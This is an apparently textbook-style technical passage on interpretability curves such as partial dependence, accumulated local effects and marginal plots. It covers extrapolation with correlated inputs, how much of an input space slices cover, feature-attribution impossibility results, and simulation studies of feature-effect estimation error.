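A marginal plot can mislead because the other inputs also change along the curve. Suppose a model returns $x_2$ and never uses $x_1$, and the two inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The marginal plot for $x_1$ is then the line $0.9t$, because cases with a high $x_1$ tend to have a high $x_2$. The plot shows the effect of $x_2$ as if it were an effect of $x_1$. A correlated input can also cancel a real effect, which is why the loan model's marginal plot for income is flat.

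Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects* (ALE) to avoid both problems. The idea is to average the model's slope, instead of its output, among the cases near each value, and then to add the slopes up:

$$ALE_j(t)=\int_{z_0}^{t}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\;\middle|\;X_j=z\right]dz-\text{constant}.$$

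The lower limit $z_0$ lies at the bottom of the input's range, and the constant gives the curve a mean of zero over the data. To estimate the curve for any model, including one without smooth slopes, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Cut the range of input $j$ into $K$ intervals with edges $z_0,z_1,\dots,z_K$, so that each interval holds about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, run the model twice, with input $j$ at the upper and the lower edge of the case's interval and everything else unchanged. Subtract the lower result from the upper one.
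3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and subtract the mean of the resulting curve over the data.

Before the final subtraction, the height of the curve at the edge $z_m$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\Big[s_j\big(z_k;x^{(i)}\big)-s_j\big(z_{k-1};x^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cases in interval $k$ and $s_j$ is the slice from the first section. An ALE curve therefore consists of short pieces of individual curves, each taken near the case it belongs to.

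If the interval edges are at incomes of 20, 40 and 60, applicants A, B and D from the loan example fall in the first interval and C falls in the second. Raising income from 20 to 40 raises the scores of A and B by 10 and lowers D's by 10, an average change of +3.3. Raising it from 40 to 60 raises C's score by 10. The ALE curve therefore rises by 3.3 over the first interval and by 10 over the second, while the partial dependence curve rises by 5 over each.

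ALE also needs less computation. It takes two model runs per case, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence takes one run per case for every plotted value. With 50 plotted values, partial dependence takes 25 times as many runs as ALE.

If the model is additive, ALE recovers each input's contribution correctly however the inputs are correlated, because the other inputs' contributions cancel in the subtraction. Partial dependence does too, but marginal plots don't.

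However, ALE can't settle the disagreement between $f$ and $g$. For $g$, the same calculation gives a fall of 6.7 and then no change. When debt is always exactly half of income, even the smallest change to income alone produces a combination that never occurs in the data. ALE's small steps stay among real cases only if the inputs vary enough independently of each other. If they do, two models that agree wherever there are data have the same ALE curves, even if they differ elsewhere.

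### Three curves for one model

To compare the three curves, take the model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\tfrac12x_2^2+x_1x_2,$$

and let both inputs be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The formula is the whole model, so nothing below is due to a bad fit. Among cases with $x_1=t$, the other input has a normal distribution with mean $0.9t$ and variance $1-0.9^2=0.19$, which is a standard deviation of 0.44.

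For partial dependence, $x_2$ keeps its overall distribution, with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1:

$$PD_1(t)=t+\tfrac12.$$

For the marginal plot, we use the mean of $x_2$ among cases with $x_1=t$, which is $0.9t$, and the mean square, which is $0.81t^2+0.19$:

$$M_1(t)=t+\tfrac12(0.81t^2+0.19)+0.9t^2=t+1.305t^2+0.095.$$

ALE averages the model's slope along $x_1$, which is $1+x_2$, over cases with $x_1=z$. This average is $1+0.9z$, and integrating it from $0$ to $t$ gives the ALE curve, $t+0.45t^2$, up to a constant.

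The mean of $t^2$ over the data is 1, so subtracting each curve's own mean gives these results:

| | Centred curve | $x_1=-2$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $t$ | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| ALE | $t+0.45(t^2-1)$ | −0.65 | −1.00 | −0.45 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| Marginal plot | $t+1.305(t^2-1)$ | 1.92 | −1.00 | −1.31 | 1.00 | 5.92 |

If the inputs were independent, all three curves would be the line $t$. Because the inputs are correlated, the curves differ even in whether $x_1=-2$ goes with a low or a high output.

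The partial dependence value at $x_1=-2$ is mostly an average over cases that almost never occur. Real cases with $x_1=-2$ have values of $x_2$ around −1.8, but partial dependence assigns $x_1=-2$ to every case in the data, and half of them have a positive $x_2$. A positive $x_2$ is at least $1.8/0.436=4.1$ conditional standard deviations above −1.8, and only about one in 55,000 real cases with $x_1=-2$ would have one. Only 17% of the cases in the average have an $x_2$ within two conditional standard deviations of −1.8. We know this model's formula, so its predictions for the other cases are at least what the formula was meant to give, but a trained model's predictions for them would be guesses.

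### What each curve tells a reader

Partial dependence is the model's average output when $x_1$ is set to $t$ in every case. Here the curve has slope 1 everywhere, but among real cases with $x_1=-2$, the model's slope in $x_1$ averages −0.8 and is negative for 97% of them. Using the curve to predict how a small increase in $x_1$ would change the output for those cases would therefore usually give the wrong direction.

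The marginal plot shows the output we should expect if all we know about a case is that $x_1=t$. At $t=-2$ this is well above average, because such cases nearly always have a strongly negative $x_2$, which makes both $\tfrac12x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ large. It would be a mistake to call this an effect of $x_1$.

ALE describes how the output responds to small changes in $x_1$ at each value of $x_1$, using only cases near that value. At −2 its slope is −0.8, which is correct for the cases there. The curve can mislead over longer distances because each stretch of it comes from different cases. Between −2 and 0 the ALE curve rises by 0.2, but raising $x_1$ from −2 to 0 in a typical case at −2, with $x_2=-1.8$, would lower the output by 1.6.

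In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) describe methods like partial dependence as true to the model but not to the data, and methods like the marginal plot as true to the data but not to the model. They list accumulated local effects (ALE) among the methods for readers who want to respect both the model and the data, but warn that ALE plots can look odd when inputs interact.

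That warning comes from Grömping, who works through the model $200+x_1-0.5x_2+0.1x_1x_2$. Every individual curve for $x_2$ is a straight line, and so is the partial dependence curve, with a slope of 0.5, but the ALE curve bends. Its slope falls from 0.86 at $x_2=40$ to 0.14 at $x_2=60$ when the correlation between the inputs is −0.9, and rises from 0.14 to 0.86 when the correlation is +0.9. An analyst could easily mistake the bend for diminishing or increasing returns in $x_2$, when it only reflects which values of $x_1$ occur with each value of $x_2$. Grömping concludes that ALE plots are defective because they move part of the interaction into the curve for a single input.

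Apley had already defended this behaviour, using the model $x_1x_2$. With standard normal inputs and a correlation of $\rho$, the partial dependence curve is flat and the ALE curve is the parabola $\rho(t^2-1)/2$. (Apley's 2016 formula omits the division by 2.) When $\rho$ is large and positive, raising $x_1$ tends to raise the output when $x_1$ is positive and lower it when $x_1$ is negative, and the parabola shows this. Apley adds that nobody should interpret either curve without looking at the interaction.

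Grömping is right that an ALE curve shouldn't be read as the shape of the model's response. But this doesn't justify using partial dependence for flexible models, because Grömping accepts that partial dependence has a severe extrapolation problem with those models. When inputs are both correlated and interacting, no single curve per input is enough.

Recent guides give simpler advice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) tells clinical researchers not to use partial dependence when inputs are highly correlated, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends ALE as a robust alternative. This is a sensible default, but readers who follow it still need to know that a bend in an ALE curve may come from the data.

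### Useful inputs that are unrelated to the outcome

Correlated inputs can also produce a steep curve for an input that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose cooks want to know how much flour is in a bowl, so they record the total weight $x_1$ and the weight of the empty bowl $x_2$. They choose bowls without regard to the amount of flour. The right model is $x_1-x_2$. Its partial dependence and ALE curves for the bowl's weight both fall by one gram of flour for each gram of bowl. But the marginal plot is flat, because the bowl's weight alone doesn't help predict the amount of flour.

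Statisticians call an input like the bowl's weight a *suppressor variable*: it doesn't predict the outcome, but it lets the model remove noise from an input that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a classifier that must tell two classes apart. One input contains the class plus noise, and the other contains only noise. If the two noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear classifier gives the inputs weights in the ratio

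$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c=0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the ratio is −2.4, so the partial dependence curve for the pure-noise input is more than twice as steep as the curve for the informative input.

Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that standard, the marginal plot is right and partial dependence is wrong. But the steep partial dependence curve is useful for checking a model for faults, because the model does depend on the input. If the kitchen's record of bowl weights became unreliable, the flour estimates would suffer, and a reader couldn't tell this from the flat marginal plot. A reader might wrongly take the steep curve as evidence that heavier bowls hold less flour or that the model has a fault. Removing the input because an expert finds it irrelevant would make the model worse.

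### Showing where the data are

The least intrusive remedy is to leave the curves unchanged and show which parts of them have data nearby. Many plots have a row of tick marks along the axis, one for each case, but these show only how common each value of the plotted input is. With 10,000 cases in the two-input example, about 230 would have ticks to the left of −2. The plot would look well supported there, although almost certainly none of those cases has a positive $x_2$.

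Readers can learn more from the dots that Goldstein and colleagues recommend adding to individual curves. In one of Grömping's forests, the dots lay on short stretches where the curves rose, although the curves fell elsewhere. The curves' average was nearly flat because only a minority of them were rising at any value of the input.

An analyst can also test in advance whether the inputs depend on each other. Molnar and colleagues point out that dependent inputs can have a correlation coefficient close to zero, because the coefficient detects only straight-line relationships. They recommend adding at least one measure that detects other kinds of dependence. They also advise against evenly spaced plotting values, which can create unrealistic cases even when the inputs are independent. If a few incomes are far higher than the rest, an even grid puts most of its values in the gap between those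 few and the others. Using quantiles of the data as the plotting values avoids this problem.

Checking inputs two at a time can still miss an empty region. Suppose three inputs vary independently except that the product of their signs is always positive. Any two of them are then independent, so every scatterplot of two inputs looks full and every pairwise test finds no dependence. But moving one input across zero in any case makes the product negative, so every individual curve enters a region with no data as it crosses zero. Only a check on all three inputs together can detect this.

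### Shortening the slices

A stricter remedy is to draw each individual curve only as far as the data support it. Hooker and Mentch use a solid line where the input's value is plausible given the case's other inputs, and a broken line beyond that range. In the two-input example, 95% of real cases with $x_2=0$ have an $x_1$ between −0.85 and 0.85, so the solid part would cover less than half of the span from −2 to 2.

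Shortened curves are hard to summarise. If we average them at each value of the input, only cases that could plausibly have that value contribute, so the result moves towards the marginal plot and takes on its faults. Grömping advises against this averaging for that reason. If we instead average the slopes of the shortened curves at each value and add up those averages along the input's range, we get ALE.

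Grömping proposes dividing the cases into groups by an input strongly correlated with the one being plotted, then drawing a partial dependence curve for each group over that group's range only. In a dataset of 392 cars, engine size and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. With the cars split into five groups by horsepower, predicted fuel economy fell steeply with engine size among the least powerful cars but hardly at all among the most powerful. A single curve for all the cars would also have used predictions for cars with large engines and little power, which are absent from the data.

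Grouping reduces extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it, because the inputs may still be correlated within a group. It also accounts for only one correlated input at a time, although that input can serve as a proxy for others. For example, horsepower rises with weight and the number of cylinders, so cars with similar horsepower are also fairly similar in weight and number of cylinders. A model with many unrelated clusters of correlated inputs needs many groups, each with few cases.

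### Slicing in other directions

If two inputs always move together, an analyst can slice along the direction in which they move. Brenning (2021) does this in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* using *principal components*, which are uncorrelated combinations of the inputs, ordered so that the first few capture as much of the variation as possible. For each point on the slice, a program converts the components back into the original inputs and runs the unchanged model on them.

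Brenning applied the method to a random forest that recognises rock glaciers, slowly creeping masses of frozen ground, at 1,000 places in the Chilean Andes. The forest had 46 inputs, 40 of which described the texture of satellite images, and a typical texture input had a correlation of 0.92 with the input most similar to it. Three plots along principal components replaced 46 plots of single inputs and covered 71.6% of the variation in the inputs. When Brenning analysed the texture inputs separately, the first component was roughly their average, and the predicted probability of a rock glacier rose with it.

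In the two-input example, the components are proportional to the sum and the difference of the inputs. They are independent, so partial dependence, ALE and the marginal plot give the same curve along each of them. But the curve for the sum shows what happens when both inputs rise together, so it doesn't show the effect of changing $x_1$ alone, which may be what we wanted to know.

The method also doesn't always keep slices inside the data. Principal components are uncorrelated, but Brenning notes that they are sure to be independent only if the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. If the cases form a ring, a slice along a component can pass through the empty middle.

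Brenning's second transformation keeps one input and removes its linear relationship with each of the others, with the aim of singling out that input's effect. In the two-input example, it replaces $x_2$ with $w=x_2-0.9x_1$. Holding $w$ fixed while $x_1$ changes means that $x_2$ rises by 0.9 for each unit of $x_1$, and the partial dependence becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[t+\tfrac12(w+0.9t)^2+t(w+0.9t)\Big]=t+1.305t^2+0.095.$$

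This is exactly the marginal plot. The transformation keeps the slice among realistic cases only by again attributing the correlated input's effect to $x_1$.

### When the empty regions matter

All these remedies treat predictions outside the data as a nuisance, which is reasonable only if future cases will resemble past ones. If the lender opens a branch in a town where people with high incomes have little debt, someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 may apply. Applicant A's individual curve shows that the model would give this person a score of 60. If the lender's rules cap scores at 55, the curve has exposed a fault that none of the four past applicants triggered, and that an ALE curve or a marginal plot would have averaged away or never reached. A typing error can also give a model an impossible combination of inputs, such as a pregnant man.

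Molnar and colleagues accept that extrapolation can be appropriate for learning how sensitive a model is outside the data. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give a related example of two inputs with equal effects and a strong negative correlation. The effects nearly cancel in past data, so a measure that follows the data would give both inputs low importance. But both will matter if someone later controls them separately.

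The cases used to draw a curve therefore don't have to be the ones used to train the model. Before choosing them, Grömping suggests asking what kinds of cases people will use the model on and what kinds it gives valid answers for. An analyst who expects the new branch to attract different applicants can compute partial dependence over a sample that resembles them. Even if the training data included no such people, the curve will correctly show what the model would predict for them.

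Those predictions are harder to judge because there are no outcomes to compare them with. If no rule, such as a cap on scores, settles what is right, an analyst can still check how far the data determine the curve. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) draws the partial dependence curve for every model in a set of models that predict almost equally well, and treats regions where the curves diverge as undetermined by the data. For the loan models $f$ and $g$, the two curves meet at an income of 40 and differ by 10 points at 20 and at 60, so an analyst would correctly conclude that the data on these applicants don't show what income does. Agreement between the curves is weaker evidence, since models of the same type may make the same mistake where there are no data.

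## Theory: how much of the input space a set of slices covers

A set of slices misses most combinations of input values, even when the inputs are independent, so that every combination is plausible. Checking every combination is rarely possible. Ballester-Ripoll and Pajarola (2018), in *Visualization of High-dimensional Scalar Functions using Principal Parameterizations*, count about $3\times10^{14}$ combinations for a model with only eight inputs and 64 values of each, which would take nine years to check at a million model runs per second. An inspector therefore has to sample, and the chance of finding a failure depends heavily on how many inputs must take particular values at once to cause it.

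### A failure that needs several inputs at once

Suppose a model has 20 independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and fails only when $k$ particular inputs are all above 0.9. An inspector who doesn't know this picks 100 random base points and, through each one, draws one slice per input. Each slice takes ten model runs, with its input set to 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so the 2,000 slices take 20,000 runs.

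A slice changes only one input. It can enter the failing region only if at least $k-1$ of the $k$ inputs are already above 0.9 at the base point, which happens with probability

$$p_k=0.1^k+k\times0.9\times0.1^{k-1}.$$

The first term is the chance that all $k$ inputs are high, and the second is the chance that exactly one of them is not. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 slices enters the region is $1-(1-p_k)^{100}$. If the inspector instead uses the 20,000 runs for random cases, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-0.1^k)^{20{,}000}$.

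| Inputs that must be high ($k$) | Share of base points with a slice that hits | Chance that any of 2,000 slices hits | Chance that any of 20,000 random cases hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 19% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 0.37% | 31% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.046% | 4.5% | 18% |

For $k=4$, both methods produce two failing runs on average, but the failures from slices come in clumps. If a base point lies inside the failing region, all ten runs fail on each of the 16 slices along the other inputs, and one run fails on each of the remaining four slices, for a total of 164 failures. Only 1% of sets of 100 base points contain such a point, but these clumps account for 1.64 of the two expected failures.

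Two-input slices do worse for the same number of runs. On a ten-by-ten grid, the 190 two-input slices through a single base point take 19,000 runs. At least one of them enters the region if two or more of the four inputs are high at the base point, which has a 5.2% chance.

With random testing, the inspector has to check 20,000 unrelated outputs against some standard, a disadvantage the table doesn't show. On a slice, the inspector can compare each output with its neighbours, and a sudden jump looks suspicious even to an inspector who doesn't know the right answer.

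That advantage disappears if the inspector looks only at average curves. Suppose the failure adds 60 points to a score and $k=4$. In the most likely kind of hit, one of the 100 curves in one of the 20 plots jumps by 60 points at its last value. The average curve in that plot rises by 0.6 points at that value. Over all possible base points, only one curve in 1,000 jumps, so the exact partial dependence rises by 0.06 points.

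Individual curves can also hide the failure. If the base point lies in the failing region, 16 of its 20 curves are 60 points too high from end to end. They look like normal curves for an unusual case, and centring them removes the offset. Only the other four curves have a jump.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share $q$ of cases, then $n$ independent random cases all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. This probability drops to 5% when

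$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

An inspector who sees no failure in $n$ random cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 20,000 cases the bound is 0.015%, which doesn't rule out the failure with $k=4$, whose rate is 0.01%. Ruling it out would take 30,000 cases without a failure, and ruling out the failure with $k=5$ would take 300,000.

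The rule requires independent cases drawn from the population on which people will use the model. The 20,000 runs along the slices aren't independent, because the 200 runs that share a base point each differ from it in at most one input. If two of the four critical inputs are low at the base point, all 200 runs miss the failure. The inspector has 100 independent tests, one per base point, so the rule gives a bound of 3%, which is 200 times the bound from 20,000 random cases.

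Giving each of the 2,000 slices its own base point would raise the chance of a hit for $k=4$ from 31% to 43% without any extra runs. The chance would remain well below the 86% for random cases because the ten runs on each slice would still share 19 of their 20 values.

### How far a random slice travels before it meets a boundary

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a model fails on typical cases, but a rare failure can still lie very close to a particular case. With classifiers, a tiny, well-chosen change to an image can often push it across the *decision boundary*, the surface where the predicted label changes.

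To see whether a slice would reveal this, take a case at distance $r$ from a flat boundary, and let $w$ be the direction of length 1 that leads straight to it. Along another direction $v$ of length 1, the slice meets the boundary at distance

$$t=\frac{r}{|v\cdot w|}.$$

If $v$ is a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, its squared components add up to 1, so the average of $(v\cdot w)^2$ is $1/d$. A typical $|v\cdot w|$ is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$, and $t$ is about $\sqrt d$ times $r$. For a random slice with $m$ dimensions, the projection of $w$ onto the slice has average squared length $m/d$, so the nearest boundary point on the slice is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far away as the nearest one overall.

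A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d=3{,}072$ inputs. A random line through the image meets the boundary about 55 times as far away as the nearest boundary point, and a random plane about 39 times as far. A ten-dimensional slice reduces the factor to 18. Reducing it to 2 takes 768 dimensions, a quarter of the total.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that the factor is close to $\sqrt{d/m}$ with high probability when $m$ is a few hundred or more. For single lines ($m = 1$), the factor varies widely. With 3,072 inputs, half of all random lines meet the boundary more than 82 times as far away as the nearest boundary point. One in 20 meets it within 28 times that distance, and about one in 36 million within ten times.

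Drawing more random lines improves the estimate slowly. Along the best of 1,000 lines, the boundary would typically still be about 16 times as far away as the nearest boundary point. An optimiser that searches all combinations of the same 1,000 directions would find a boundary point only 1.8 times as far away as the nearest one.

Slices along single inputs may do better or worse than random ones. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 inputs, each of these slices also meets it 55 times as far away as its nearest point. If the boundary depends on only one input, the slice along that input meets it at the nearest point.

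The theorem extends to real decision boundaries, which are curved, if they are flat enough. This condition is very strict for a single line. With 3,072 inputs and 80% confidence, the boundary's radius of curvature must be about 17 million times the distance to it. Fawzi and colleagues found that the formula works in practice for slices of more dimensions. They tested 1,000 images per network on random slices with a hundredth of all dimensions. For these slices, the formula predicts that the boundary is 10 times as far away within the slice as in the full space. The average ratio they measured was 11.0 for LeNet, a small network, on images of 3,072 inputs, and 10.4 for the much larger VGG-19 on bigger images.

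### Why a saddle can look like a minimum

Researchers also commonly use random slices to show a network's *loss surface*, its error as a function of its weights. They often want to know whether training ended at a minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, or at a saddle, where it rises in some directions and falls in others.

Near a point where the surface is level, there are perpendicular directions with curvatures $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N$, positive where the loss bends up and negative where it bends down. Along a direction with components $v_i$, the loss changes by

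$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa_i v_i^2$$

after a step of size $\alpha$. If the components are random with a mean square of 1, the expected curvature of the slice is the sum of all the $\kappa_i$. Downward directions therefore disappear from view if upward ones outweigh them.

*Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) gives the example of a saddle with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and 800 of curvature −1. The curvature along a random line has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times1{,}800}=60$, so the loss curves downward along only about one line in 2,300. In a simulation of 10,000 random planes, about 0.5% showed a saddle (a normal approximation gives 0.3%). The others made the point look like a minimum, although the loss falls in 800 perpendicular directions. When upward and downward directions are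 equally common, Böttcher and Wheeler estimate that a random plane fails to show the saddle about a quarter of the time.

The same thing happened with two trained image classifiers. ResNet-56 has 855,770 weights, and its extreme curvatures were 5,007.9 and −16.4. A random plane showed a bowl, while a plane through the two extreme directions showed a saddle. DenseNet-121 has about seven million weights and extreme curvatures of 1,937.5 and −109.1. Its random plane also showed a bowl, but a short move along the most negative direction cut the training loss to less than a tenth of its value. The loss on test images was high at that point, so the move did not lead to a better classifier.

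Doknic and Möller recount a defence of random planes. Li and colleagues checked surfaces that looked convex and found that the most negative curvature was tiny compared with the most positive. This holds for ResNet-56, where the ratio is 0.3%, but less well for DenseNet-121, where it is 5.6%. A random plane gives a reasonable picture of the average curvature, but to rule out a downward direction, an inspector has to search for the most negative curvature. Software can do this without computing the full matrix of second derivatives.

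### What most projections look like

Projections of data have a similar weakness. In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved that most one-dimensional projections of a large, high-dimensional dataset look approximately like a normal distribution (a bell curve) if most points lie at about the same distance from the centre and most pairs of points are nearly at right angles as seen from there. Many datasets with a clear structure meet these conditions, so most of their one-dimensional projections look approximately normal despite that structure.

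For example, take two equally large clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with centres ten standard deviations apart. A projection onto the line through the centres shows two separate humps. On a random line, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, to 0.3 standard deviations, and the two humps merge into one bell curve. An analyst who looked at a few random projections would find no sign of the clusters.

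*Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) adds error bounds for datasets of finite size. *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) extends the result to two or more dimensions, so most scatterplots of such data look like the same round cloud. An ordinary-looking random projection is therefore very weak evidence that the data have no structure. *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) points out that the informative projections are the ones far from normal, and analysts have to search for them. A search can mislead, because when there are about as many points as dimensions, even pure noise has projections far from normal. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) work out exactly which of these projections a broad class of search algorithms can find.

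### When a few directions are enough

Some models with many inputs depend on only a few combinations of them. The employee score in the loan example, $40+0.5x_1-x_2$, depends only on the number $0.5x_1-x_2$, so one line graph of the score against this number shows the whole model.

*Active subspace* analysis looks for such combinations. It uses the gradient $\nabla f$, the list of the model's slopes along each input, and averages its products over random inputs:

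$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(X)\,\nabla f(X)^{\top}\big].$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions $w_1,w_2,\dots$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the model's mean squared slope along $w_i$. For the employee score, the gradient is always $(0.5,-1)$, so the eigenvalues are 1.25 and 0. If all eigenvalues after the first $n$ are zero, the model depends only on $n$ linear combinations of the inputs. If $n$ is 1 or 2, a single plot can show the whole model.

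If the remaining eigenvalues are small, the plot is a good approximation. Let $F$ be the best prediction of $f$ from the first $n$ combinations. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-F)^2\big]\le c\sum_{i>n}\lambda_i,$$

where $c$ depends on the distribution of the inputs and is 1 for independent standard normal inputs. Kundu and Wycoff (2025), in *Active Subspaces in Infinite Dimension*, extend these results to models whose input is an entire function, such as the speed of a jet of fluid at every point across its inlet. They also show that an estimate of $C$ from $B$ random gradients has an average error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$.

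An estimate from sampled gradients can still miss a rare failure. In the model with 20 inputs, the output jumps at the edge of the failing region. If the failure adds a constant, the gradient is the same on both sides of the jump, so no number of sampled gradients would reveal it. A failure with sloping edges changes the gradient, but sampling detects the change only if a sample lands on a slope. If $B$ fresh random gradients all lie within the chosen directions, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about $3/B$ of inputs have gradients outside those directions.

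Averaging over the whole input space also hides where an input matters. Ballester-Ripoll and Pajarola note that an input may be important only at extreme values, so they draw a three-dimensional curve for each one. One coordinate is the partial dependence, and the other two summarise how the rest of the function changes shape as the input varies.

### Inferring a slice from an attribution

Instead of drawing slices, many analysts use *feature attributions*, which give each input a single number for its contribution to one prediction. They often treat a positive number as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, which amounts to guessing the slope of an individual curve.

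In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this inference can fail completely for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods. Both methods are *complete*, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over a set of baseline cases. They are also *linear*, so in an additive model, an input's attribution depends only on that input's own function.

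Suppose income contributes $h(x_1)$ to an additive score, and incomes of 20, 40 and 60 are equally common in the baseline. For an applicant with an income of 40, the attribution must be

$$h(40)-\frac{h(20)+h(40)+h(60)}{3}.$$

Let $h(40)=0$, and let $h$ rise by half a point per thousand between 35 and 45. If $h(20)=-10$ and $h(60)=40$, the attribution is −10. If $h(20)=-40$ and $h(60)=10$, it is +10. The slice near the applicant is the same in both models, but the attribution changes sign because the models differ far from the applicant, at 20 and 60.

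Bilodeau and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 generalises this. For any shape the slice might take near a case, and any number, some model has a slice of that shape and that number as its attribution. The theorem assumes that some baseline cases lie outside that stretch of the slice, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local shape with straight lines elsewhere, as neural networks can. It follows (Theorem 3.3) that no rule using only the attribution can tell two possible slices apart more reliably than random guessing, if the rule has to work for every model in the class.

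That is a worst-case result, and trained models might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from attributions whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the tests. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the case, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The researchers established the right answers with a short slice, running each network at 20 values of the input with everything else fixed.

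*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that these theorems rely on complex functions, and proves that attributions to single inputs also fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. Attributions to whole groups of inputs can work on those simple functions. The objection overstates how complex the theorems' functions are, since Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples need only two straight pieces outside the local stretch.

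Direct evaluation becomes expensive when several inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in its inputs, and ask whether it rises by $\varepsilon$ anywhere in a box where $p$ inputs each vary by up to $\delta$. They run the model at $n$ random points in the box and count any rise as a detection. Their formula for the chance of detecting a rise of $\varepsilon$ is

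$$1-\left(1-\Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^p\right)^n.$$

With ten inputs, $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, they conclude that roughly 20,000 runs give a chance of over 90%. The formula gives 88% for 20,000 runs and reaches 90% at about 22,000. But the formula assumes the peak lies well inside the box. If the peak is at a corner, the detectable region around it is half as wide along every input, so the 2 in the formula drops out and a 90% chance takes about 22 million runs. With a single input, 11 runs are enough even if the peak is at the end of the input's range.

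Better sampling can reduce these numbers, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that without further knowledge of the model, the number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This holds however one chooses where to run the model, including along slices.

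## Computer experiments: how far the pictures are from a known truth

With real data, nobody knows the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome, so an analyst can't measure how far a curve is from it. In a simulation, researchers choose a formula, generate data from it, train a model on the data, and compare the model's curves with the formula's. Because a slice shows the model's predictions exactly, this comparison measures the error a reader would make by treating the slice as the true relationship.

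### Four sources of error

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split this mistake into four parts. Let $C(t)$ be the true curve and $\hat C(t)$ the curve an analyst computes from a trained model and a finite set of cases. Over many repetitions with new data, the mean squared error at $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat C(t)-C(t))^2\big]=(\text{model bias}+\text{estimation bias})^2+\text{model variance}+\text{estimation variance}.$$

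Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over models trained on many datasets. Model variance is how much the curve changes from one of those models to the next. The two estimation terms arise because the analyst draws the curve from a limited number of cases.

For partial dependence, the estimation variance is the variance of the individual curves at $t$ divided by the number of cases. After centring, only interactions contribute to this variance, for the same reason that only they contribute to heterogeneity. When Heiß and colleagues drew curves from a formula instead of a trained model, ten cases were enough for an input without interactions. ALE needs more data because each interval uses only the cases inside it. For the same input, ALE's error dropped sharply only once there were as many cases as intervals.

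### Boosted trees and correlated inputs

One of the three test formulas is $x_1+\tfrac12x_2^2+x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, the same model that gave three different curves in the section on correlated inputs. The second is a standard benchmark, $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-\tfrac12)^2+10x_4+5x_5$, and the third is a physics formula for the interference of two waves. The last two have independent inputs. Each setting also includes two inputs that have no effect, for totals of four, seven and six inputs.

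For each formula, the researchers generated 30 datasets of 1,250 cases and 30 of 10,000, with some noise in the outcome. On each dataset they trained XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, and a *generalised additive model* with pairwise terms, which adds up smooth functions of one or two inputs. They trained each model twice, once with carefully tuned settings and once with settings chosen to overfit.

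The table compares each curve for $x_1$ from the tuned trees with the same kind of curve for the true formula. It gives the mean squared error, using cases left out of training. The outputs have different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Formula | Inputs | Partial dependence, 1,250 cases | Partial dependence, 10,000 cases | ALE, 1,250 cases | ALE, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
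| $x_1+\tfrac12x_2^2+x_1x_2$ | correlated | 0.301 | 0.180 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
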